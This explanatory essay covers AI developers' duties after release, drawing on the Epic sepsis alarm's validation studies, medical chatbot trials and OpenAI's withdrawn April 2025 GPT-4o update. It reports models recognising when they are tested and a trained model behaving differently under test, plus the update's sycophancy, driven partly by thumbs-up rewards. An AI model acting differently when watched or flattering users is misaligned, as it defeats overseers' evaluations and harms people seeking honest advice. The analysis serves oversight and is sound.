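# What AI developers owe after release: testing, monitoring, documentation, disclosure, repair and constraint

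## What developers owe after release, and why testing beforehand is not enough

An AI system is released, or deployed, when it enters at least partial use outside testing. Developers test the system before release, sometimes for months, but strangers start to depend on it afterwards. A developer's obligations then resemble those of a car maker or a drug company: to keep testing the product, monitor how it behaves, keep records, tell people about faults, fix them, and restrict or withdraw whatever it cannot fix in time. European and American law enforces some of these obligations with deadlines and penalties. Much of the rest depends on professional custom and company promises.

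Responsibility falls on three parties. The *developer* builds the model, the *deployer* uses it in a product or organisation, and the *host* runs it on its own computers. One company may be all three, as OpenAI is for ChatGPT.

### Six duties

Testing has to continue after release because the data a system receives in use can differ from the data it was built or tested on, a change called *distribution shift*. A new hospital or a new language, for example, may bring *out-of-distribution* inputs, which are unlike those in the original data. The check that takes the fewest resources is an *offline evaluation*, which runs the system on a fixed set of prompts or records without live users. An *A/B test* gives some live users the new version and others the old one, which makes the comparison realistic but exposes some people to a version that may be worse.

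*Post-deployment monitoring* is any measurement of a system's behaviour, use or effects after release. Much of the data is *production traffic*, the requests that users send and the responses they get. The rest comes from complaints, incident reports and field studies. Production traffic isn't selected to make a point, so it shows how people really use the system. But it usually comes without correct answers to compare against, so the responses are hard to score.

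Documentation means recording what the system is, which version ran when, and why the developer built it that way. The best-known public record is the *system card*, a developer's report on a model's tests, safeguards and known limitations. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that companies adopt system cards unevenly. Versions also need names. A *snapshot* is one fixed version of a model, while an *alias* is a lasting name that the developer can reassign to different snapshots, so a customer who uses the alias may get a different model from one day to the next.

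A developer also has a duty to disclose the limits it knows about at release and the failures it finds later. Sometimes this means taking back a reassurance, as when Anthropic in 2026 raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. A *serious incident* is a failure grave enough that a law or code requires the developer to report it, though the threshold differs between laws.

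Repairing a fault involves finding its cause, correcting it, and checking that the correction worked and broke nothing else. Developers can do a *rollback*, which returns a live service to an earlier version, before they understand the cause. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update that had passed its tests. A *canary release* applies a change to a small share of traffic first, so that developers can catch a fault before it reaches everyone.

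Constraint is for faults that will do harm before they can be repaired. The developer can switch off a feature, limit who may use it, or withdraw the system altogether, though each of these measures also takes something away from honest users. The developer can take them only while it controls access to the model. Once it has published the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), it cannot take back the copies.

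Other industries already have duties after release. American product-liability law often requires a seller who learns of a danger after the sale to warn buyers, and car makers recall vehicles with safety defects. Makers of medicines and medical devices must report harms that come to light in use. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration combines doctors' observations with population data, which can lead to a new warning label or a drug's removal from the market. The paper also reports that incident reporting in health care works best when standard corrective actions follow it, and that accident investigation has sharply cut transport deaths only in high-income countries. Collecting reports does little unless somebody has to act on them. AI developers have less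 excuse for delay than car makers, because they can change a hosted system remotely and at once.

### What a passed test leaves open

A language model often gives different answers to the same question. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. Answers still vary at temperature zero, even though the server then always picks the most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, traced most of this remaining variation to server load. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computers round, the order can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. When two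 tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the server picks, and the answers differ from that point on.

Engineers can remove this source of variation by keeping the order of addition the same for every batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a widely available serving program that does this. The fix makes faults easier to reproduce, and so to repair, but it doesn't address the variation that arises when users phrase questions differently from testers.

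Users also bring tasks that no tester planned for. The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to over 70% in the year to mid-2025, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University digest of research by Harvard, Duke and OpenAI. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) adds that people use the product for a broader range of tasks over time. A test set that matched usage in mid-2024 would have been badly weighted a year later, even if the model had not changed. Ziosi and colleagues observe that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, so developers could foresee more than they do. But *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) points to effects that a developer cannot reliably anticipate, such as what happens when two AI systems interact.

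A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each company's closed models the newest did best. Some of this accuracy may come from differences in format, since about three quarters of the test transcripts were chats, against a little over half of the real ones. But the models did much better than guessing, and the companies have since released stronger ones.

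The evidence is mixed on whether models that can identify a test when asked also behave differently because of it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, but also a finding that when reasoning models mention being tested, this has little effect on their behaviour. At least one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Observing real use partly avoids this problem, though a model might also detect the monitoring.

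Even without these difficulties, testing before release would miss rare failures that occur every day at the scale of public use. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in every million responses. The chance of at least one such answer in *n* independent responses is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ. In a test of 1,000 prompts, that chance is about 0.1%, so the developer will almost certainly see no failures. A 95% chance of seeing even one would require roughly three million prompts. ChatGPT's users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. At one response per message, the same failure rate would produce about 2,500 dangerous answers a day. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026) relays a figure of 1.2 billion weekly users, up from about 700 million in mid-2025.

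The example assumes that test prompts and real requests come from the same distribution, which favours the tester. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about real evaluations, which typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries. It adds that the risk often comes from the few queries most likely to draw out the bad behaviour, so the 2,500 answers might go mostly to people asking about one subject. Developers can fairly object to a demand for zero failures, because any product with a billion users will hurt somebody and its benefits grow with its audience too. They should still look for the failures, because they could predict from the arithmetic that some would occur.

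### The served system and its layers

What a user reaches is more than a set of weights. Around the weights sit several layers that a company can alter while leaving the model itself untouched:

- The *system prompt* consists of standing instructions that the developer or deployer places before the user's messages. A changed sentence there can alter the tone of every answer, or what the model refuses.
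- Filters, often small separate models known as classifiers, inspect requests or answers and stop some of them.
- Routing sends each request to one of several models, perhaps a cheaper or a more restricted one.
- Tools, such as a web browser or a calculator, widen what the model can read and do, and with it the ways it can go wrong.
- Numerical precision is the number of digits the host keeps in its calculations. Hosts reduce it to save memory and money, a step engineers call quantization, and Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a vendor's technical post, notes that the same model gives different outputs at different levels.

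A case from July 2026 shows how misleading it can be to ignore these layers. When Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 came back online on 1 July, its score on one debugging benchmark fell from 86.2 to 25.9, and many people concluded that the model had become worse. *Judge the whole stack, not the model card* (Saxton, 2026) attributes the drop to a new safety classifier that sent anything that looked related to security to another model. The benchmark scored each diverted task as zero, and only three of the twelve tasks reached Fable 5. This is one practitioner's account of one small run, but the mechanism is plausible. It would mean that the weights were no worse, but that a programmer whose routine bug fix tripped the classifier still got a different service.

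A test result therefore applies to a whole configuration on a given date. If the company changes a layer and publishes nothing, the old result continues to circulate even though it describes a configuration that users can no longer access. A *silent update* is a change to a released system's behaviour that the company does not publicly tie to a named version and date. By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, dated 9 June, includes a dated changelog. When the company changed some of the model's safeguards two days later, it revised the description to match and listed the revision there. The entry is brief, but outsiders can at least tell that something changed.

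### Who can see what

A developer knows how it trained a model and what its tests found, but it may know very little about what happens after release. Stein and colleagues divide the missing information into three kinds. *Model integration and usage information* covers who uses a model and in which products, industries and countries, and hosts usually hold it. *Application usage information* covers what people do with a product, as shown in logs and user feedback. Deployers receive it and hosts process it, though users and deployers often expect hosts to respect their privacy. *Impact and incident information* covers accidents, near misses and wider effects on society. The people affected may not know that an AI system was involved.

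When a recruitment product marks applicants down because of their names, the applicant sees only a rejection. The recruiter sees one firm's rankings, and the deployer could compare rankings across all its customers. The host could tell how many other recruitment products run on the same model, but only the developer can retrain it. None of them alone can establish that the model discriminates, find out how widely, and fix the problem.

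The duties therefore have to be divided among the developer, the deployer and the host. The developer tests and repairs the model and tells deployers about its limits. The deployer tests the product in its own setting, watches for harm there and reports faults back. The host keeps track of the configuration it serves and can cut off access. The exact division depends on the arrangement. Microsoft hosts Mistral's model Mistral Large, and Duolingo built a language-learning product on OpenAI's GPT-4, so information has to pass between companies. OpenAI runs ChatGPT itself, so it can't use a boundary between companies as an excuse. Getting information is harder when a model's weights are openly published, because anyone with suitable hardware can host the model and nobody has to report anything.

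Stein and Dunlop recommend that large companies make a senior employee, with a supporting team, accountable for risks after release. Stein and colleagues go further and want governments to collect and link all three kinds of information, since companies have little incentive to share it. The obvious risk is to privacy. Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of people's chats would limit political freedom, which is a reason to begin with aggregate figures and incident reports rather than collecting conversations.

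### How far monitoring methods have come

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-4, is the fullest survey of current practice. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. One workshop was for federal agencies, another was for invited outside experts, and the third and largest had 157 participants. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks and excerpts from the papers into six categories of monitoring.

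| Category | Question | Some difficulties reported |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Few reliable reference answers; gradual decline is hard to detect |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs lie scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Little research on how users and systems influence each other |
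| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Deceptive behaviour is hard to detect |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Many organisations do not look for breaches of their terms of use |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | No settled measures of benefit; open-weight models are hard to follow |

Rao and colleagues found wide agreement that monitoring is necessary, but much less on how to do it. Best practices, validated methods and even common terms are still "nascent". Workshop participants complained that they had no standards to monitor against and that it was unclear what to do after finding an anomaly. They also described commercial pressure to move fast and weak incentives to report incidents. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, while the reverse was true of security. This may mean that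 researchers have neglected human factors that practitioners deal with daily.

These are the views of interested experts, not measurements of which methods catch faults. The literature search stopped in June 2025, before the current generation of models. NIST AI 800-4 gives companies no proven monitoring procedure to apply, and it lists "Who is responsible for monitoring?" as an open question.

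## How a sepsis alarm and medical chatbots fared outside the laboratory

Hospitals keep records of what later happened to their patients, so researchers can check an AI system's past predictions against the outcomes. This is easier in medicine than in most other fields. The best-studied of these systems is an alarm for sepsis, a severe reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail.

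### The Epic Sepsis Model

About one in three patients who die in an American hospital has sepsis. Treatment works best early, when the signs are still easy to mistake for something else. In 2018 Epic Systems released a model meant to warn staff in time. More than half of American hospitals use Epic's record-keeping software.

The Epic Sepsis Model adds up weighted items from a patient's electronic record and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 100. It recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes, and staff get an alert when it reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. Epic developed the model on records from three health care organisations and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for telling patients with sepsis from those without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

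In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, University of Michigan researchers Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at their own hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At the hospital's threshold of 6, it flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. Its *sensitivity*, the share of sepsis cases it flagged, was 33%. About 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

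Even these figures overstate how useful the alarm was, because doctors were already treating many of the patients it flagged. Only 183 of the 2,552 sepsis patients both set off an alert and had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 stays the model flagged. However, Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* notes that 60% of the patients the model missed got timely antibiotics anyway.

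Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote it, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the study's figures differed from Epic's largely because the two defined sepsis and its onset differently. Epic had counted whatever hospitals billed as sepsis, and billing habits vary. It had also dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong given those definitions. But a hospital buys an alarm to find the cases its doctors have overlooked, and Epic's figure did not measure how well the alarm did this.

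In a second Michigan study on this point, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the model on 77,582 hospital stays in three ways. The AUROC was 0.87 when they used every score up to the patient's discharge, and 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. When they excluded every score that came after the first sign of treatment, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture, the AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

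The likely cause is *label leakage*, in which information about the answer slips into a model's inputs. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics. The order enters the record and raises the score, which triggers an alert about sepsis that the doctor already suspects. In 85% of the sepsis cases, some sign of treatment came before the patient met the formal criteria, so there were many opportunities for leakage. Part of the fall may only reflect how little a hospital knows about a patient in the first hours. Epic replied, in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that other organisations had used the same model in different workflows and published good results for patients. That is possible, since an alert that tells a doctor nothing new may still prompt a nurse to act sooner. But the claim is about the whole workflow, so a hospital that copies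 only the software has no reason to expect the same benefit.

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses complained that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports the same surge elsewhere. Between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, daily alerts across the 24 hospitals rose by 43%, even though the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Nurses had to deal with the extra alerts whether or not they were correct. The researchers did not measure accuracy, but many of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker.

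### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift comes in at least three kinds, which need different repairs. Let *x* be the patient data given to the model and *y* be whether the patient develops sepsis.

- *Covariate shift* is a change in the inputs, P(*x*), while the chance of sepsis for any given set of readings, P(*y* | *x*), stays the same. The cancelled operations of 2020 had this effect, because they took healthier patients off the wards. Developers have to test the model on the new mix and may need to collect more examples of it.
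- *Label shift* is a change in the base rate, P(*y*), while ill patients still look as ill patients did before. A new threshold is often enough.
- *Concept shift* is a change in P(*y* | *x*) itself, so that the same readings now mean something different. A new virus that causes fever and fast breathing can do this to a model that learned from bacterial infections. So can a hospital policy of ordering blood cultures for more patients, since each order then signals less suspicion. The model has learned a relation that no longer holds, and the developer usually has to retrain it.

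The pandemic probably brought all three at once.

Base rates alone can ruin an alarm. Suppose that one has a sensitivity of 80% and a *specificity* of 90%, meaning that it stays silent for 90% of the patients who are well. The chance that an alert is right, known as the *positive predictive value*, is

(sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

In a ward of 1,000 patients, the alarm flags 80% of those who are ill and 10% of those who are well. If 20% of the patients are ill, it flags 160 ill patients and 80 well ones, so 67% of its alerts are right. If only 5% are ill, it flags 40 ill patients and 95 well ones, so 30% of its alerts are right. The AUROC does not reflect this difference, because it is based on comparing one ill patient with one well patient, regardless of how many there are of each.

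### The revised model

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and a hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had all tuned it first. Staff saw alerts from the new version while the old one ran silently, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. For each health system, they picked the threshold at which the new version caught 60% of sepsis cases.

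| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Threshold needed | AUROC | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one everywhere. On the same patients, the old model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its alerts were right 7% to 14% of the time. The repair also seems to have addressed the fault that Kamran and colleagues exposed, because the new version still scored 0.80 to 0.90 when measured against the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. When it was right, its typical lead over the clinicians ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan.

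The table also shows that one hospital's result transfers poorly to another. MetroHealth has the best AUROC, but an alert in Oregon is more likely to be right because sepsis is more than three times as common there. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of 14, it would have caught well under 60% of its cases. The new version also gives no reliable score in the first hour until a blood count comes back, and the researchers left out the 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases that met the criteria within that hour without a blood count.

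An untuned copy did worse on a stricter test. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the standard version at three hospitals near Boston, with the scores hidden from staff. When the researchers used each patient's highest score, as most studies do, the AUROC was a good 0.86. But nurses receive alerts throughout a patient's stay. When the researchers checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed a score within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

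Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend that hospitals silence repeat alerts for some hours. Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence and found that the AUROC dropped further, to 0.53. Patients who later develop sepsis often have an early false alarm, which can silence a later, correct alert. A hospital should therefore test its muting rule together with the model, since staff receive only the alerts that the rule doesn't mute.

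There is also some doubt about what counts as early. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge* reports that 153 clinicians, shown eight real cases, would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the definition that both recent studies used. The typical warning near Boston came two hours before that point. On those numbers, many "early" alerts would arrive after a good doctor had started antibiotics, although clinicians are probably quicker when reading a tidy case description than when working a night shift. None of these studies measured whether the new version saves lives.

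In August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study, more than 100 organisations were still running the original model, so their patients did not benefit from Epic's repair.

### When the public asks a chatbot

A nurse can look at the patient and decide that the alarm is wrong, but someone at home with a chatbot and a bad headache has much less to go on. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford studied how people manage when using a chatbot this way in a randomised trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. The trial's main figures appear in Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026).

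The trial had 1,298 participants in the UK. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who is always out of breath. Participants had to name a likely condition and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine.

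When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models did no better than the control group, identifying a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and choosing the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%.

The two drops have different causes. When naming the condition, people using the models scored about 60 points lower than the models did alone, so nearly all of the failure arose in the conversation. When choosing what to do, the models alone were already wrong 44% of the time, so better conversation could have prevented only some of the errors.

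The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) gives three reasons for the failure in conversation. People often did not know what information the model needed, small changes in how they phrased a question produced very different answers, and the replies mixed good and bad advice that people struggled to tell apart. A doctor deals with the first problem by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this missing step the "preformulation gap". Benchmarks give the model a case already put into medical form, whereas a patient arrives with a worry and a few details. The paper proposes scoring whether a model asks the key questions first and whether it corrects a patient's unsafe plan.

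One fair objection to the trial is that its participants were acting. They could not check whether their neck was stiff, and a person who is really ill might describe the symptoms better, or might panic and do worse. Heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement* pointed out that the models were also out of date by the time of publication, and far stronger ones have since replaced them. The trial's scores are therefore not a reliable measure of today's chatbots. The trial also found that tests without people badly overestimated what people would achieve with the chatbots. That finding holds up better, because there is little evidence so far that stronger models have closed the gap.

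The newer evidence is mixed, and none of it repeats the Oxford design on current models:

- OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, in January 2026. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, researchers gave it 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. In 52% of the emergencies it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. No lay user stood between the case and the model here, so muddled descriptions cannot be the explanation.
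- Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, summarises a more favourable study of a platform built specifically to assess symptoms. People were less uncertain after using it and made more appropriate use of health care. A purpose-built tool may avoid some of the trouble that people have with open-ended chat.
- A Google chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients while doctors watched. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), the doctors never had to stop a conversation on safety grounds, though they corrected or added to as many as six. Zero stops in 98 is weaker evidence than it sounds. If 3% of conversations needed stopping, a run of 98 without one would still happen about 5% of the time. The study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it.
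- In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), researchers gave a random selection of patients access to a chatbot around real visits to the doctor. The doctors found these patients easier to talk to and clearer about their symptoms. The patients themselves were less satisfied and less inclined to follow medical advice. Whether that harms them depends on how good the advice was, but no test of medical knowledge would have revealed it.

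A much larger trial may help settle how much people gain from the model itself. It compares people who use the Chinese model DeepSeek with people who use a search engine. Its registry entry, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, lists 6,360 participants and a completion date of July 2025.

### A procedure for testing after release

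These studies suggest a routine that a developer could follow for any system of this kind.

1. **Test at new sites, silently at first.** The system runs on live data while staff see nothing, as it did near Boston, and the developer compares its output with what happened to the patients. The first sites should be those least like the ones where the developer built the system. Epic's original model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Other developers' models need the same treatment: Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, took a model from Duke University's hospitals to the emergency departments of another health system.
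2. **Break the results down by subgroup.** Near Boston, results were similar across sexes and races but not across ages. Among patients under 34 the alarm caught only 35% of sepsis cases and almost never raised a false alarm. Among those over 69 it caught 67%, but it also flagged 32% of the patients without sepsis. A lower threshold for the young might fix the first problem, because the model ranked young patients well. It would not fix the second, because the model ranked old patients less well. Only 54 of the young patients had sepsis, so the 35% could easily be off by 13 points in either direction.
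3. **Test on later periods and watch the alert rate.** Knowing whether an alert was right takes days or weeks. Counting alerts takes no time at all, and in 2020 the count alone would have shown within three weeks that something had changed.
4. **Put the system in front of the people who will use it, with a control group.** Without the control group, the Oxford researchers could not have known that a search engine did as well. Replaying stored conversations is cheaper but cannot show what a person does with the answer.
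5. **Repeat the tests after every change.** That includes changes to a threshold, a muting rule or a system prompt. Running the old version silently beside the new one, as the four health systems did, gives the cleanest comparison.

Developers cannot test their models in every hospital, let alone on every patient, but they do not have to do the testing alone. In the four-system study, each site ran the same analysis on its own records, and the researchers pooled the results without moving any patient data. Epic said in a statement reported by the journalist Anuja Vaidya that it already advises customers to validate and customise its models locally.

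Advice alone is not enough. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that hospitals commonly install sepsis alarms without validating them, and a small hospital may lack both the statisticians and the cases needed to do so. The developer is better placed to supply the silent mode, the analysis code and a clear definition of the outcome, and to gather the results so that other hospitals learn of a fault found in one. The hospital can supply the records and choose a threshold that is acceptable to its staff.

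With a consumer chatbot such as ChatGPT Health, no hospital shares this work, so all of it falls to OpenAI. The Oxford team wants trials with real users before release, like those for new medicines. A full clinical trial of every version would probably take longer than the version stays in use. But the Oxford trial needed only online volunteers and written scenarios, and a company could repeat a trial of that size for each major model.

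### What health regulators require

American law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment, with an exception for some tools that support a clinician who can check their reasoning. Hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2022 guidance, the agency clarified that it considers software a device if it raises an alarm for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis.

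A device maker normally needs new FDA permission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. That rule suits a pacemaker better than a model that needs regular retraining. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan*, which sets out changes in advance. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks for three parts. The first describes each planned change, such as retraining a sepsis model every year on a hospital's recent patients. The second is a protocol that fixes the data, the tests, the pass marks and how the update will reach users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might interact. The developer can release the retrained model without asking the FDA again if it passes the tests, and otherwise the old version stays in use. A change outside the plan may need a new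 application.

The plan turns the fifth step of the procedure into a commitment that a regulator can enforce. The developer sets the pass marks beforehand, so it cannot lower them after seeing the results. But plans are optional, and because they govern changes that the developer makes to the model, they do little about changes in the patients.

The FDA relies mainly on reports to learn of harm from devices in use. A manufacturer has 30 days to report that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, and five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. The European Union's device rules set a general limit of 15 days for serious incidents, 10 for a death and two for a serious threat to public health. They also require manufacturers to collect data on their products in use instead of waiting for complaints.

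Incident reports are better at revealing a broken pump than an alarm that fails to sound. When a sepsis model misses a patient, the record shows a case of sepsis that nobody caught early, which also happened often before there were models. The Michigan researchers had to go through all the hospital stays to count the 1,709 missed cases, which nobody could have found by reading incident reports. The FDA seems to recognise the difficulty, since in September 2025 it asked the public how best to measure the performance of AI devices in real use.

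General chatbots mostly fall outside medical device regulations, because these depend on what the maker intends the product for. A company that offers health information and disclaims diagnosis can usually avoid them, even if many users ask its chatbot whether to go to hospital.

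## The GPT-4o update that passed its tests and was withdrawn within days

Nobody records how most chatbot advice turns out, so developers often rely on whether users liked it. In April 2025, relying on user approval misled OpenAI into releasing a faulty update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered or agreed with people against their own interest. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). This account, published on 2 May, days after OpenAI withdrew the update, is the main evidence for what happened inside the company. It is franker than most companies' accounts of their own mistakes.

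### How OpenAI trained the update

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. To make such an update, engineers take a base model already trained on a large body of text and train it further, first on good answers written by people or other models and then by reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, each response is scored on a set of *reward signals*, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Engineers test many small changes separately and then combine them into one candidate model.

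The April candidate combined changes in how user feedback was handled, changes to memory (what ChatGPT retains from a user's earlier conversations) and more recent data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

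It isn't clear whether OpenAI had trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data before this update. Willison (2025), in a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that the company apparently had not, since it had collected the data for years. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before its *Expanding* post, describes such feedback as a normal part of training. The update may only have given the feedback more influence.

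OpenAI has not published the weights of its reward signals, but invented numbers can show how two harmless changes do damage together. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and the model can give a frank reply or a flattering one. The primary signal rates the frank reply higher by *p*. The thumbs signal rates the flattering reply higher by *a*, and it has a share *w* of the total weight. The frank reply's overall lead is

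(1 − *w*) × *p* − *w* × *a*.

Let *p* be 0.2 and *a* be 0.4. If engineers give the thumbs signal a weight of 0.3, the frank reply leads by 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.02. Suppose a different change, perhaps to the training data, lowers *p* to 0.15. Without the thumbs signal, the frank reply leads by 0.15. With both changes, its lead is 0.105 − 0.12 = −0.015, so training starts to favour flattery. An engineer who tested each change separately would have seen the frank reply win both times.

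### Why four checks missed it

OpenAI did test the combined model, in four ways.

| Check | What it covered | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | No test tracked sycophancy |
| Expert spot checks | How the model felt to experienced staff who talked with it at length | Testers disliked the tone and style but did not name sycophancy |
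| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Sycophancy harms people who ask in good faith |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage patterns | Users liked the new version |

The gap in the offline evaluations was avoidable. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Tests for sycophancy had existed outside the company for years. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces them to Perez and colleagues, who found in 2023 that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer.

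Such a test would also have needed far fewer prompts than the search for a one-in-a-million failure, which takes millions. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) measured how often an assistant validated the user under several personas. The ordinary persona did so in 78% of its answers and a mildly sycophantic one in 94%. About 200 prompts per version are enough to tell those rates apart with confidence. The April update was a different system, but OpenAI called it "noticeably more sycophantic", so a test of similar size would probably have caught it.

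The A/B test had a different weakness. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings and then judged it partly by those ratings. A model that had learned to flatter users would do well because it flattered them. Testing it on more users would have made OpenAI more confident in the result without correcting this bias.

In the spot checks, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed this against good scores and happy users, and released the update. It later called that decision "the wrong call", and Willison considers it the biggest mistake in the affair.

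The decision looks worse in hindsight than it did then. Testers may well have felt uneasy about earlier versions that turned out fine, and a company that stopped for every such feeling would release very little. But OpenAI could have delayed the launch for a few days to investigate. The testers could have collected the replies that bothered them, and engineers could have written a few hundred similar prompts to compare the old and new versions.

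### From rollout to rollback

The whole episode took less than a week:

- On Thursday 24 April OpenAI began the rollout, and it finished on Friday 25 April.
- Over the weekend, staff watched early usage, internal signals and user feedback. By Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended.
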